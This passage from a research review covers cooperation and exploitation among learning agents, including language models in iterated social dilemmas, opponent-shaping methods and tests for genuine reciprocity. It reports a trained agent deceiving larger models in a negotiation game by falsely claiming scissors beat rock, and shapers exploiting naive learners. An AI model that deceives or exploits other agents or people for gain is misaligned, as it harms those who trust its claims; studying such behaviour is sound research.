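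Instructions and set-up also affect whether models cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. When the models played a single round, the five newer ones nearly always defected. The average payoff was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. It rose to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, with a 0.8 probability of another round after each one. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which better-scoring models became more common, and the average reached 0.99. Selection favoured cooperation here because the population already contained models that reciprocate.

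The same model's cooperation rate can vary widely between experiments. GPT-4o contributed nothing about 80% of the time in the public goods game of Tewolde and colleagues, but *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) measured a cooperation rate of 99.7% for it in a different contribution game. Experiments can also ask models for complete strategies instead of single moves. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) did this for the IPD and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The way an experiment handles unreadable answers can also affect the score. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), which tests GPT-5.2 and three other models in ten-round games, counts an answer as a defection if the program still can't read it after one retry.

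### A shaper that keeps its memory in the prompt

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tested whether one language model can steer what another learns. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters. Each player answered with a single token (a word or part of a word), such as C or D, and was penalized if the token wasn't an allowed move.

The method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and Shaper. Shaper uses a recurrent network's memory to carry information across the co-player's updates. Most language models are transformers, which have no such memory, so ShapeLLM puts the information in the prompt. The shaper sees the last outcome and a running count of all earlier ones, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The count continues across the co-player's updates. It doesn't record the order of outcomes, so the shaper can't tell from it whether the co-player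 has recently become more cooperative. The co-player, a naive learner, sees only the last outcome.

Training repeats the following steps, with PPO for both players:

1. The two models play five games in parallel, each lasting 20 rounds.
2. The naive learner updates on its rewards from those games.
3. After five such episodes, the shaper updates on its total reward over all of them.

The updates change only a small set of weights added to the original model, called a LoRA adapter. As written in the paper, the shaper's objective sums rewards along one sequence of episodes, although the co-player learns from five games at once. According to Meulemans and colleagues' analysis, such an objective gives the shaper too little credit for its influence on the co-player, but the error is smaller with five games than with the 16 in their experiment.

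### Exploitation in competitive games

The researchers ran five random seeds per game, and ten for two naive learners in Chicken. After training, each pair played 100 games together. Average payoffs per round were:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | -0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | -0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

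This IPD gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so cooperation is worthwhile with less reciprocity from the co-player than on the 1/-1/2/0 scale. The shaper still exploited the naive learner, and the two scores imply that the shaper cooperated in about 3% of rounds and the naive learner in more than 99%.

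The naive learner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. One likely reason it kept cooperating is that it hardly ever tried defecting. At that rate it would defect about once in 400 rounds, or once in four updates, which gives it very little evidence that defecting would raise its payoff. A related problem appeared when the researchers reversed the order of the actions in the prompt. Both models then started out cooperating almost every time, and in some runs they kept doing so until the researchers added a bonus for trying both moves.

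The learners' initial cooperation can't fully explain the shapers' advantage. In another test, naive learners initially cooperated only about a quarter of the time, and shapers trained against them still averaged a payoff of 3.98, compared with 0.07 for the learners. Presenting the payoffs as a table narrowed the gap, with averages of 3.50 and 0.53, but the shapers still earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

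As a control, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes within each episode. Both players again averaged 1.00 in the IPD, so a count alone doesn't produce shaping. But the real shaper also kept its count across episodes, optimised its reward over all five of them, and in the IPD had a learning rate a tenth of its co-player's. Slow learners can lead faster ones to cooperate even without a shaping method, as they did in Wolfe and Plotkin's population, so a control with unequal learning rates would have been useful.

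The shapers also faced only the learners they had trained with. Each test with a different starting policy used a newly trained shaper, so these tests don't show that an already trained shaper could exploit an unfamiliar learner.

### Cooperation with changed incentives

In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. A player who hunts stag alone gets 0, and the other gets 3. Either matching choice is an equilibrium, so the difficulty is settling on the better one. Two naive learners settled on hare in nine of ten runs and averaged 1.30. With a shaper, whose interest in this game coincides with its co-player's, the players settled on stag in all five runs and both averaged 3.96.

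The cooperative IPD gave a similar result for a different reason. The researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which is more than the 4 it gets by exploiting a cooperator, and left the naive learner's payoffs unchanged. Two naive learners again averaged 1 each, while the shaper averaged 5.88 and its co-player 2.86. A player that already prefers mutual cooperation can therefore lead a self-interested learner to cooperate. In the ordinary dilemma, the same method produced nearly complete exploitation, so this result is not evidence that it leads to cooperation there.

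The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs. In the resulting equilibrium, the shaper cooperated, because cooperation raises the sum whatever the other player does, and its co-player defected. Every experiment with a shaper paired it with a naive learner, the same kind of partner against which COALA-PG agents learned to extort, so the paper does not show how two shapers would behave toward each other.

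### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to cooperation

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* aimed at cooperation between self-interested agents. It first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, by ordinary reinforcement learning against themselves. There were three games of ten rounds each:

- **The IPD.** The payoffs were 3/0/5/1, and the prompt called the moves A and B to make the game harder to recognise.
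- **Split No-Comm.** Two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other at 1. Each sends one free-form message, and then both say how many coins they want.

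If the players together ask for more coins than there are, they receive shares in proportion to their requests. When both ask for all ten, each gets five, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per player. When the player with the losing hand asks for none, the other gets all ten, worth 100, an average of 50 per player. Chance decides who holds the winning hand, so both players gain over time if each gives way when it holds the losing one.

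All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the IPD, their payoffs started above the mutual-defection level and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, the agents truthfully told each other their hands but still asked for every coin. Cooperative habits from earlier training thus did not survive training on the agent's own reward, at least for models of this size.

### Advantage Alignment for language models

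The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, which weights the co-player's current gain by how well the agent has done so far. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, again with a LoRA adapter, and made two main changes to Advantage Alignment.

The original method needs a network that predicts returns, which is hard to train reliably for a language model. The new version plays a group of complete games with the same random hands or item values and compares their returns. The advantage of a turn is its return minus the average return at that turn in the other games. Comparing complete games avoids generating many alternative continuations of every conversation, which would take too much computation. Every token the agent writes in a turn receives the same advantage.

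The other change is that the agent plays half of its games against an earlier version of itself instead of the current one. An adapter is small, so the program can store many earlier versions.

Tests with three seeds show what each part contributes. Without the Advantage Alignment term, all agents became greedy, even though they still played against earlier versions of themselves. Without those earlier versions, the average in Split No-Comm fell from 111.4 to 82.7, about the level of greedy play. Without the group comparison, agents in Trust-and-Split made no progress. When the weight of the Advantage Alignment term, β, was too large, agents could increase the term by lowering their own advantages, so the researchers chose the smallest value that reliably led away from greedy play.

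### Greedy partners and trained exploiters

The main results come from eight seeds. In the IPD, Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperates. Against an opponent that always defects, they lost the first round and then defected. In the table below, the greedy and cooperative partners in Split No-Comm are fixed programs. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy partner is a language model trained on its own reward, and the cooperative partner is one trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

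| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

A greedy partner gains little from an Advantage Alignment agent and would usually earn more by cooperating. Agents trained on the summed reward are far easier to exploit. Advantage Alignment agents also take more than an equal share from partners that always cooperate, so they resemble the agents from mixed pools that cooperate only as much as their partners require.

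The averages include failed runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight seeds ended in greedy play. If those two runs scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. Two runs also failed in Split No-Comm. The paper attributes the poor runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to generate text and those used in its updates, after which the agents often stopped following the required format.

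In the harder games, prompting a model did not work as well as training it. An untrained model prompted to play tit-for-tat roughly did so in the IPD, but it did not cooperate robustly in the two splitting games.

The researchers also trained new agents to exploit a fixed partner in Trust-and-Split. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began to profit against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model, set to low reasoning effort, accepted the claim and gave up coins. The same training against fixed Advantage Alignment agents led the new agent to cooperate, in line with the payoffs in the table. This is good evidence that Advantage Alignment agents are robust to that kind of learner, but an attacker with another training method or more time might still find a weakness.

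GPT-5 Nano, which hardly ever cooperated in Affonso's IPD, was exploitable in the same way, also at low reasoning effort, although cost limited the experiment to one seed. A model that rarely cooperates in a matrix game can therefore still be deceived once its partners can talk.

### How much carries over to deployed agents

The shaping in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* works through the co-player's weight updates, so it can affect a deployed model only if the developer trains that model on data from those interactions. A model with fixed weights can still adapt within a conversation, but the experiment didn't test that. The exploitation of GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 Nano is closer to how models are currently used, because their weights never changed. The attack on GPT-5 Nano took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost $300 in access fees.

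There is less evidence that learning-aware training would make a deployed model cooperative. The successful Advantage Alignment runs all used one model family. When the researchers applied the same prompt and settings to Olmo3, another 7-billion-parameter model, it degenerated into producing malformed text with all three random seeds. They did not tune the settings for Olmo3, so the failure may be avoidable, but a developer can't assume that a prompt and settings that work for one model will work for another, even one of the same size.

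Short games with narrow choices leave out much of what a deployed agent does. ShapeLLM agents could communicate only through their moves, and the agents in Trust-and-Split sent one message per round about a single number. Longer negotiations give agents more ways to build trust and to abuse it. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied over 16,000 private conversations in a conquest game where players could make and break alliances. Language-model agents kept their deals more reliably than humans and accepted 67.6% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for humans. Changes to the prompt alone raised the agents' win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, a Qwen model made 143 explicit promises about its contributions and broke 13.3% of them. Both studies used models without learning-aware training, so they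 identify behavior that such training would need to address but don't test whether it would help.

Weis and colleagues' results suggest a simpler approach, since agents that took the whole history of a game as input learned to cooperate when trained against varied partners with an ordinary policy gradient. Language models also take the history as input. Language-model agents trained without the Advantage Alignment term became greedy, but this does not rule out the simpler approach, because their partners were earlier versions of one agent. Such partners are much less varied than random policies, and few of them may reciprocate. A direct test would train a language model against many fixed partners that respond differently to cooperation, without telling it which one it faces.

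## Checking a claim that agents have learned to cooperate

Average reward alone can't establish that agents have learned to cooperate. If two agents both earn the payoff of mutual cooperation, they may be reciprocating, or each may cooperate with any partner, even one that exploits it. If only one of them earns a high reward, it may be exploiting the other. Several tests can rule out explanations such as unconditional cooperation and exploitation, and it makes sense to start with the easiest to run.

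DUOS, the learned update rule from the section on training partners, is a useful example because *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* ran most of these tests on it and also tried to reproduce competing methods.

In matrix games, a DUOS agent has a memory-one policy and starts each series of matches with a random one. After every match of 20 rounds, a second network adjusts the policy. For each of the policy's five situations, this network receives how often the situation occurred, how often the co-player then cooperated, the agent's probability of cooperating and the agent's average reward. It also receives the agent's payoffs and keeps a memory of earlier matches. For each situation, it outputs a number between -1 and 1, which the agent adds to its log-odds of cooperating. A change of 1 moves a probability from 0.5 to 0.73, so the agent needs at least five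 matches to get from 0.5 to 0.99. The second network's weights stay fixed after training, and it never receives the co-player's parameters, rewards or learning rule.

### An ordinary learner as a control

The control removes the part of the method that should produce cooperation and keeps the network, memory, payoffs, partners and starting policies the same. If the ordinary learners in the control cooperate as much as the new agents, the method did not cause the cooperation.

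One of the checks on DUOS's competitors failed in this way. Reciprocator, a method that shapes co-players through rewards tied to their returns, was supposed to teach a naive learner in the Coin Game to take more coins of its own colour. Of the coins the learner took, 61.7% were its own colour, well above the 52% threshold. But in one of two control runs, which paired naive learners with each other, the figure was 53.1%, also above the threshold. The researchers therefore called the check uninformative.

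Some ordinary learners cooperate fully. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* studied Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for every move a in every situation s. When a move brings the reward r and leads to situation s′, the learner makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) - Q(s, a) ]

where α is the step size and the maximum runs over the possible next moves a′. The learner chooses the move with the higher value, except that it picks the other one with a small probability ε in order to explore. The paper proved that two such learners can go from always defecting to a policy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The proof requires these conditions:

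- The learners remember only the last round.
- Both players use the same table of values.
- The starting values are optimistic. Cooperating after mutual defection starts with a value above the return from defecting forever. Cooperating after mutual cooperation starts with a higher value still, though below the return from cooperating forever.
- The step size and the exploration rate are small.
- The discount factor γ is high enough for Pavlov to be an equilibrium.

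The learners begin by defecting, and their estimate of the value of defecting falls towards its true value. Once it drops below their optimistic estimate for cooperating, both players switch together because they share a value table. They then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection until the estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation also falls below that of cooperating, and from then on they cooperate.

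With payoffs written as CC, DC and DD, the last condition is

γ > (DC - CC) / (CC - DD)

On all three payoff scales in the first section, the right-hand side is exactly 1. No discount factor below 1 satisfies the condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to those games and doesn't contradict the experiments in which naive learners defected. It can apply where cooperation is more rewarding. In the IPD that the ShapeLLM researchers used, with payoffs of 3/0/4/1, γ only has to exceed 1/2. A control from one version of the dilemma therefore can't replace a control in another.

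The paper's simulations, with γ at 0.6, agreed with the proof. Cooperation was likely when α and ε were small, and it disappeared when ε reached 0.2. A neural-network version also learned Pavlov after training against a random player and then against itself. The guarantee is weaker with exploration, because the alternating policy then also counts as cooperative, even though players who follow it defect in half of the rounds. The proof also depends heavily on the shared table. The paper cites simulations in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time, but it has no proof for that case.

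### Self-play and cross-play

Cooperation can be tested in self-play, where an agent plays with a copy of itself, and in cross-play, where it plays with an agent from a separate training run or one trained with another method. An agent fails this check if it scores high in self-play but low in cross-play, which suggests that it relies on behavior specific to its own training run.

DUOS passed the test of pairing agents from different runs. Two copies of the same agent both cooperated in 93.4% of all IPD rounds, including the early matches when their policies were still close to random. The average payoff across copies and pairs from different runs was 2.93 per round on the 3/0/5/1 scale, where full cooperation gives 3. This is weaker evidence about self-interested agents, though, because the agents shared credit during training.

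Cross-play with other methods went less well. Mutual defection gives a score of 1, and DUOS averaged 2.58 with a LOLA agent, but 1.93 with Shaper, 1.73 with M-FOS and 1.28 with a version of POLA. Agents that cooperate reliably with others trained by the same method can therefore score close to the mutual defection level with an agent trained by a different method.

An algorithm can also rank high in self-play without cooperating much. In the Coin Game, DUOS had the best self-play score of the five tournament entrants, yet it earned only about 0.014 per step. The grid there always held one coin of each colour. By a rough calculation, two agents that took only their own coins would each have earned somewhat under 0.7, and two that took every coin would have averaged 0. DUOS's learned rule had turned into an ordinary policy gradient in this game, so it did no shaping.

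### What a tournament measures

A round-robin tournament extends cross-play to every pair of entrants. Foerster and colleagues ran an early one in the original LOLA paper. LOLA played against a naive Q-learner, a joint-action Q-learner, policy hill-climbing, and a method that changes its learning rate based on whether it is winning. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA earned the highest average return in the IPD and finished near the middle in matching pennies.

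"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" concluded from LOLA's average return in a tournament that it had shaped the other learners. But LOLA had exact gradients, which require the co-player's parameters and payoffs, and none of the other algorithms was learning-aware. The average return also doesn't show whether LOLA got its co-players to cooperate or exploited them.

The DUOS tournament had stronger competition and published the result of every pairing. In the IPD, nine entrants played 128 series of 50 matches for each pair of training runs, and could adapt during each series. An entrant's score was its average reward per round, weighting opponents equally and excluding self-play. The last column below comes from averaging the opponents' published results.

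| Entrant | Its own average | Its opponents' average against it |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 1.85 |
| LOLA with a fitted co-player model | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| Shaper | 1.94 | 1.61 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 1.35 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | 3.03 |

The winner's average is far below the 3 that mutual cooperation gives. Entrants did best against the naive learner, because most of them exploited it. DUOS averaged 3.96 per round against it, while the naive learner averaged 0.90, less than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting. DUOS would still have won without the naive learner's games, averaging 1.93 to LOLA's 1.83, with the other entrants further behind.

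DUOS won the tournament even though it lost six of its eight pairings, outscoring only the naive learner and Reciprocator. The agent that earns more wins a pairing, but the tournament score counts only an agent's own reward. DUOS lost to LOLA, for example, earning 2.58 to LOLA's 2.76, but it earned more than that only against the naive learner. Tit-for-tat likewise won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any single opponent.

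The reverse happened in the stag hunt, where DUOS won all six pairings but finished fifth of seven. A player can outscore its partner in this game only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, so counting wins rewards the agent that spoils cooperation. The hare hunter scores 3, instead of the 4 each player would get if both hunted stag.

An agent's rank also depends on which other agents are included. In Chicken, DUOS ranked first of six until the researchers added Shaper, and then it ranked third. Shaper and M-FOS tend to drive straight, and DUOS doesn't give way, so it mostly crashes when it plays either of them.

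In the Coin Game tournament, Shaper finished first with a score of 0.334 per step, ahead of M-FOS (0.194), DUOS (0.048), a naive PPO learner (-0.289) and Reciprocator (-0.559). Reciprocator's last place may partly reflect the short series, since its shaping needs more episodes than the tournament allowed. In self-play, Reciprocator had the second-highest score of the five and Shaper the lowest, so a developer who chose an agent by its tournament score would have chosen the one that did worst with copies of itself.

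### Constant defectors and naive learners

Pairing an agent with a constant defector tests whether its cooperation depends on how its partner behaves. On the 3/0/5/1 scale, an agent that keeps cooperating with the defector earns 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates only in the first round, so it averages 0.95 over a 20-round match. A score close to 0 is therefore a clear failure. In the Coin Game, Aghajohari and colleagues used both a constant defector and a constant cooperator. Playing against the constant cooperator shows whether an agent takes advantage of a partner that never retaliates. The DUOS tournament included neither a constant defector nor a constant cooperator.

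The next test is to pair the agent with a partner that learns, because an agent that cooperates with copies of itself may still have learned to exploit partners whose learning it can influence. The warning signs are that the agent gets more reward than mutual cooperation would give it and that the learner's reward falls. DUOS shows both in the IPD, where its reward per round roughly doubled over a series while the naive learner's fell by about half. The test has to last long enough for the learner to change, because a shaper may cooperate at first and defect only once its partner has become cooperative, as COALA-PG agents did.

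The learner used in the test should also differ from those in training. The tournament's naive learner took larger steps than any DUOS had trained against, and DUOS still exploited it. M-FOS had an easier test because it had trained against learners with the same step size as the tournament's. A reconstruction of COALA-PG had also trained against naive learners, but it earned only 2.02 against this one, which earned 1.93. The reconstruction had trained against neural networks that learned from batches of games, while the tournament's learner followed exact gradients, so its shaping may not have carried over.

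Researchers can also use a fresh learner to find out why agents score low. Meulemans and colleagues used one to show that LOLA agents with a long look-ahead were extorters, not unconditional defectors.

### Cooperation after each outcome

Policies that look the same in self-play can respond very differently to a defection. The table shows the probabilities that five memory-one policies cooperate after each outcome of the previous round, with the player's own move listed first. The first four cooperate on the first move. The extorter is the example from the first section. The payoffs are long-run averages on the 3/0/5/1 scale.

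| Policy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Two copies earn | A constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Pavlov | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Extorter | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Pavlov cooperates with a constant defector in every other round, so the defector's payoff alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. Because Pavlov's partner earns no more by cooperating than by always defecting, the condition for the Q-learners fails with these payoffs.

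The probability of cooperating after CD matters most for exploitability. If it stays high, the agent doesn't retaliate, and a partner can defect with little penalty. If the probability after DC or DD is low, the players may be unable to recover from a single mistake. After one mistake, two Pavlov players return to cooperation following one round of mutual defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and two grim-trigger players never cooperate again.

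Five numbers don't fully describe an agent with a longer memory. A developer can instead force one defection in the middle of a cooperative game and record both players' next moves. Observing ordinary games between trained agents is less informative because they may contain hardly any defections. LOQA agents became less likely to retaliate during training because defections were rare, and a developer could not have detected this from their self-play scores.

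### Freezing the policy

An agent that keeps changing during a series of matches may influence its partner through those changes, or its final policy alone may be enough to influence the partner. Freezing the policy tests this. The DUOS researchers recorded DUOS's policy at the end of each series against the naive learner, then replayed the series against the same learner with DUOS fixed to that final policy from the first match.

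| | DUOS keeps updating | DUOS frozen at its final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner cooperates, last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's reward per round, last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| Naive learner's reward per round, whole series | 0.90 | 1.15 |

Cooperation largely disappeared when the learner played against the frozen policy. By the end of a series, DUOS mostly defected against a partner it had already made cooperative, and this gives a new partner little reason to cooperate. If the learner had cooperated just as much with the frozen policy, the changes in DUOS's policy would have been irrelevant, and the claim that DUOS steers its partner over time would have failed.

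The test doesn't rule out that some other fixed policy would do as well. An extortionate policy that never changes also leads naive learners to cooperate, so a stricter version would freeze policies from several points in the series. The test also doesn't show that DUOS responds to what its partner learns, because a fixed sequence of policies might produce the same result. A developer could check this by replaying the recorded sequence against a learner with a different starting point or learning rate. If the learner still cooperates as much, the agent's reactions to its original partner matter less than the sequence.

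Two agents that are supposed to cooperate may fail in a different way, by cooperating only while both keep learning. Once their weights are fixed, they may drift into defection or become exploitable. This matters whenever the deployed version no longer learns.

### An exploiter trained against the agent

An exploiter test adds a partner designed to beat the agent. The developer fixes the agent's learning rule or policy and trains a new agent to earn as much as possible against it. The exploiter's reward alone is a poor measure of exploitation because it also rises when the two cooperate, so the DUOS researchers subtracted what tit-for-tat earned against the same agent.

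The exploiter saw DUOS's current policy before every match. In the IPD, it earned 0.078 more per round than tit-for-tat did, which is small compared with the extra 2 a player gets by defecting once against a cooperator. DUOS had already trained against earlier exploiters, but this made no clear difference. The gain was 0.106 before that training and fell in three of five runs. In matching pennies, the same training cut the exploiter's gain over random play from 0.376 to 0.144, and the gain fell in every run.

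An agent can score well in a tournament and still be easy to exploit. The researchers entered two versions of DUOS in a Chicken tournament, one trained on the IPD and one trained on Chicken. In this version of Chicken, a driver who swerves alone gets 1, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 4, and both get 0 if they crash. The version trained on Chicken learned to swerve for drivers who insisted on going straight. It scored 2.11 in the tournament, while the version trained on the IPD scored 1.81. But an exploiter gained 0.885 per round from the version trained on Chicken and only 0.020 from the other. Swerving improved the agent's score against those opponents and gave any future partner a reason to insist on going straight.

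A failed attempt to exploit an agent is weaker evidence than a successful one. Foerster and colleagues found no gain from attacking LOLA with higher-order gradients, but M-FOS later exploited LOLA using a genetic algorithm. Researchers should therefore report how the exploiter searched, how long it trained and what it could observe.

### Reproducing the result against a bar set in advance

Multi-agent training varies so much between runs and settings that a claim also needs a separate attempt to reproduce it. Researchers should set the threshold for success before that attempt, because afterwards anyone can call a vague resemblance a success or a failure. Aghajohari and colleagues chose the thresholds in their Coin Game experiment after seeing how the methods differed. They set the two easier ones so that every method could reach them, and made the hardest one strict because LOQA scored much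 better on large grids. Passing these thresholds therefore isn't an independent test.

Before the tournament, *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* checked its own versions of the competing methods against their papers. The researchers wrote down each check and its pass rule before they ran it, apart from one later diagnostic for COALA-PG, though not every check had a numerical target. These are the main results for the IPD:

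| What the check tried to reproduce | Bar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS exploits a naive learner | M-FOS within 0.1 of -0.51, learner within 0.2 of -2.14 | Passed: about -0.48 and -2.18 |
| LOLA agents cooperate, with exact gradients | None (published average -1.06) | Matched: -1.04 |
| Shaper exploits a naive learner in shorter series | 3.15 | Failed: 2.97, with one of three seeds above the bar |
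| LOQA learns a policy like tit-for-tat | Two of three seeds | Failed: one of three with the paper's settings, none of three with those in the released code |
| Advantage Alignment learns a policy like tit-for-tat | Cooperation probabilities after each outcome | Failed: none of six seeds |
| COALA-PG shapes naive learners | Return of 0.40 | Passed: 1.38 and 1.40 |
| COALA-PG agents from a mixed pool cooperate | Recovery of 0.5 | Failed: 0.035 |

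The results for M-FOS and LOLA are the most reassuring because another group obtained nearly the published numbers. But the LOLA replication covers only the version with exact gradients, and the version used in the tournament had to fit a model of its co-player.

Shaper's failure is weak evidence about the original paper. A Shaper trained on longer series loses reward in the tournament's format, and the researchers tested whether training in that format could recover at least half of the loss. It recovered slightly less than half, so they let Shaper play and flagged its IPD score.

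The failures of LOQA and Advantage Alignment are more serious, but they are not independent of each other. Duque and colleagues had published neither the code nor the payoffs for their IPD experiment, so the DUOS researchers rebuilt Advantage Alignment on LOQA's code and tried two sets of payoffs, with three seeds each. A fault in LOQA's code may therefore have affected both methods, and the original payoffs may differ from both sets. LOQA's result could also depend on when training stops, because its agents retaliate less as training continues. Its paper gives 4,500 training iterations in the text but 7,000 under the figure that the DUOS researchers tried to reproduce. The published settings are thus not enough to obtain the published policies reliably, although both methods might work with settings closer to the originals.

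The most important failure was in mixed-pool training, because Meulemans and colleagues had found that COALA-PG agents cooperate with each other only if naive learners are also in the pool. The recovery of 0.035 is too far below the threshold for an unlucky choice of threshold to explain the failure. The reconstruction did learn to shape naive learners, and faster than the published curve. But COALA-PG had no released code, so an unnoticed difference in the mixed pool could have caused the failure. The reconstruction normally made one optimiser step per iteration where the original made eight, but that isn't the cause, since a later run with eight steps also failed.

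The DUOS researchers also have a rival method to promote, and groups usually put more effort into tuning their own method than into getting someone else's to work well. But their reports don't look one-sided. M-FOS did better in their Coin Game check than in the original M-FOS paper, and Shaper beat DUOS in both the Coin Game and matching pennies tournaments.

COALA-PG's last place in the IPD tournament, with an average of 1.54, should count for much less than the failed mixed-pool check. After that failure, the researchers entered only agents that had trained solely against naive learners, which produces extorters. Such agents can be expected to do poorly against other shapers. They had also trained on series of 200 rounds, while the tournament used 1,000. The ranking gives no evidence of how agents from a working mixed pool would have done.

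The published mixed-pool result for COALA-PG therefore still depends on five seeds per game from the group that invented the method. A related result from Weis and colleagues has several of the same authors. The DUOS researchers provide more independent support for the underlying idea. They trained M-FOS agents first against naive learners and then increasingly against each other, and in the IPD these agents averaged 2.988 out of a possible 3. M-FOS uses both players' policies as input in that game, so the run doesn't confirm that COALA-PG agents can reach the same outcome from observed play. When the researchers applied M-FOS's own code for this curriculum to the Coin Game, only one of three seeds passed.

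## Deciding whether to deploy a learning-aware agent

An agent that passes the tests in the previous section may still serve its owner poorly or harm everyone else. This depends largely on who gains when it meets other agents that adapt. One way to study this is to treat the choice of learning rule as a game in which each developer picks a rule, the agents learn against each other, and each developer gets its agent's final payoff.

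### Choosing a rule as a game

Foerster and colleagues measured all the payoffs needed to choose between naive learning and LOLA in the IPD. The table converts them to the 1/-1/2/0 scale and lists the row developer's payoff first.

| | Other developer chooses naive | Other developer chooses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.46 and 0.72 |
| LOLA | 0.72 and 0.46 | 0.96 and 0.96 |

A developer gains 0.71 by switching from naive learning to LOLA if the other agent is a naive learner, and 0.50 if the other agent uses LOLA. LOLA is therefore the dominant choice. When both developers choose it, each gets its best result, whereas the dominant choice in the prisoner's dilemma itself leaves both players worse off. A developer also benefits when only the other one switches to LOLA, by 0.45 if its own agent is naive and by 0.24 if it already uses LOLA.

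Second-order LOLA earns less than ordinary LOLA against both rules, so adding it as a third option changes nothing. However, all these agents had access to each other's parameters and payoffs, which competing developers would rarely share. The table also covers only gradient-based rules.

When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, which searches more widely, it exploited LOLA, averaging 1.27 to LOLA's -0.09. A developer who expects to meet LOLA would prefer M-FOS, since LOLA earns only 0.96 against another LOLA agent. Using LOLA also gives almost no protection against M-FOS, because a naive learner earns only slightly less against it (-0.14) and an agent that always defects earns at least 0.

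If both developers switch to M-FOS, the result depends on how they train it. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, copies of an M-FOS agent that had trained only against naive learners scored about as low with each other as two naive learners did. Taking that to mean a payoff of roughly 0, the choice looks like this:

| | Other developer chooses LOLA | Other developer chooses M-FOS |
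|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 0.96 and 0.96 | -0.09 and 1.27 |
| M-FOS | 1.27 and -0.09 | About 0 each |

The choice between LOLA and M-FOS is a prisoner's dilemma between developers. M-FOS does better whichever rule the other developer uses, though only slightly better against M-FOS, but both developers would do better if both used LOLA. The figures come from separate experiments, so only their order matters, and even the order isn't certain. M-FOS ended up cooperating with LOLA when it was trained with PPO. M-FOS agents also cooperate with each other after the curriculum described in the section on training partners, so the dilemma would disappear if all developers used that curriculum.

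A developer can also deploy an agent that doesn't learn. Other agents can't shape a fixed tit-for-tat policy, and the best reply to it in the IPD is to cooperate, for naive learners and shapers alike. Learning awareness is more useful where reciprocity is hard to specify by hand. Similarly, Foerster and colleagues consider earlier methods that built tit-for-tat into the algorithm to be less general.

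### Which learning rules spread

Developers may copy rules that have worked for others instead of calculating payoffs in advance, in which case successful rules become more common. Two evolutionary studies model this process. Neither includes a learning-aware rule, but both test whether ordinary payoff-seeking learners could compete successfully against a different kind of learner.

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, compared two rules for players with memory-one policies. Under both rules, a player tries a small random change to its policy and keeps it if it serves the player's objective. A selfish learner keeps changes that raise its own payoff, so it is a kind of naive learner. The alternative, fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), has two objectives: to raise the sum of both players' payoffs and to reduce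 the difference between them. It pursues the sum with probability

exp(-d² / 2σ²)

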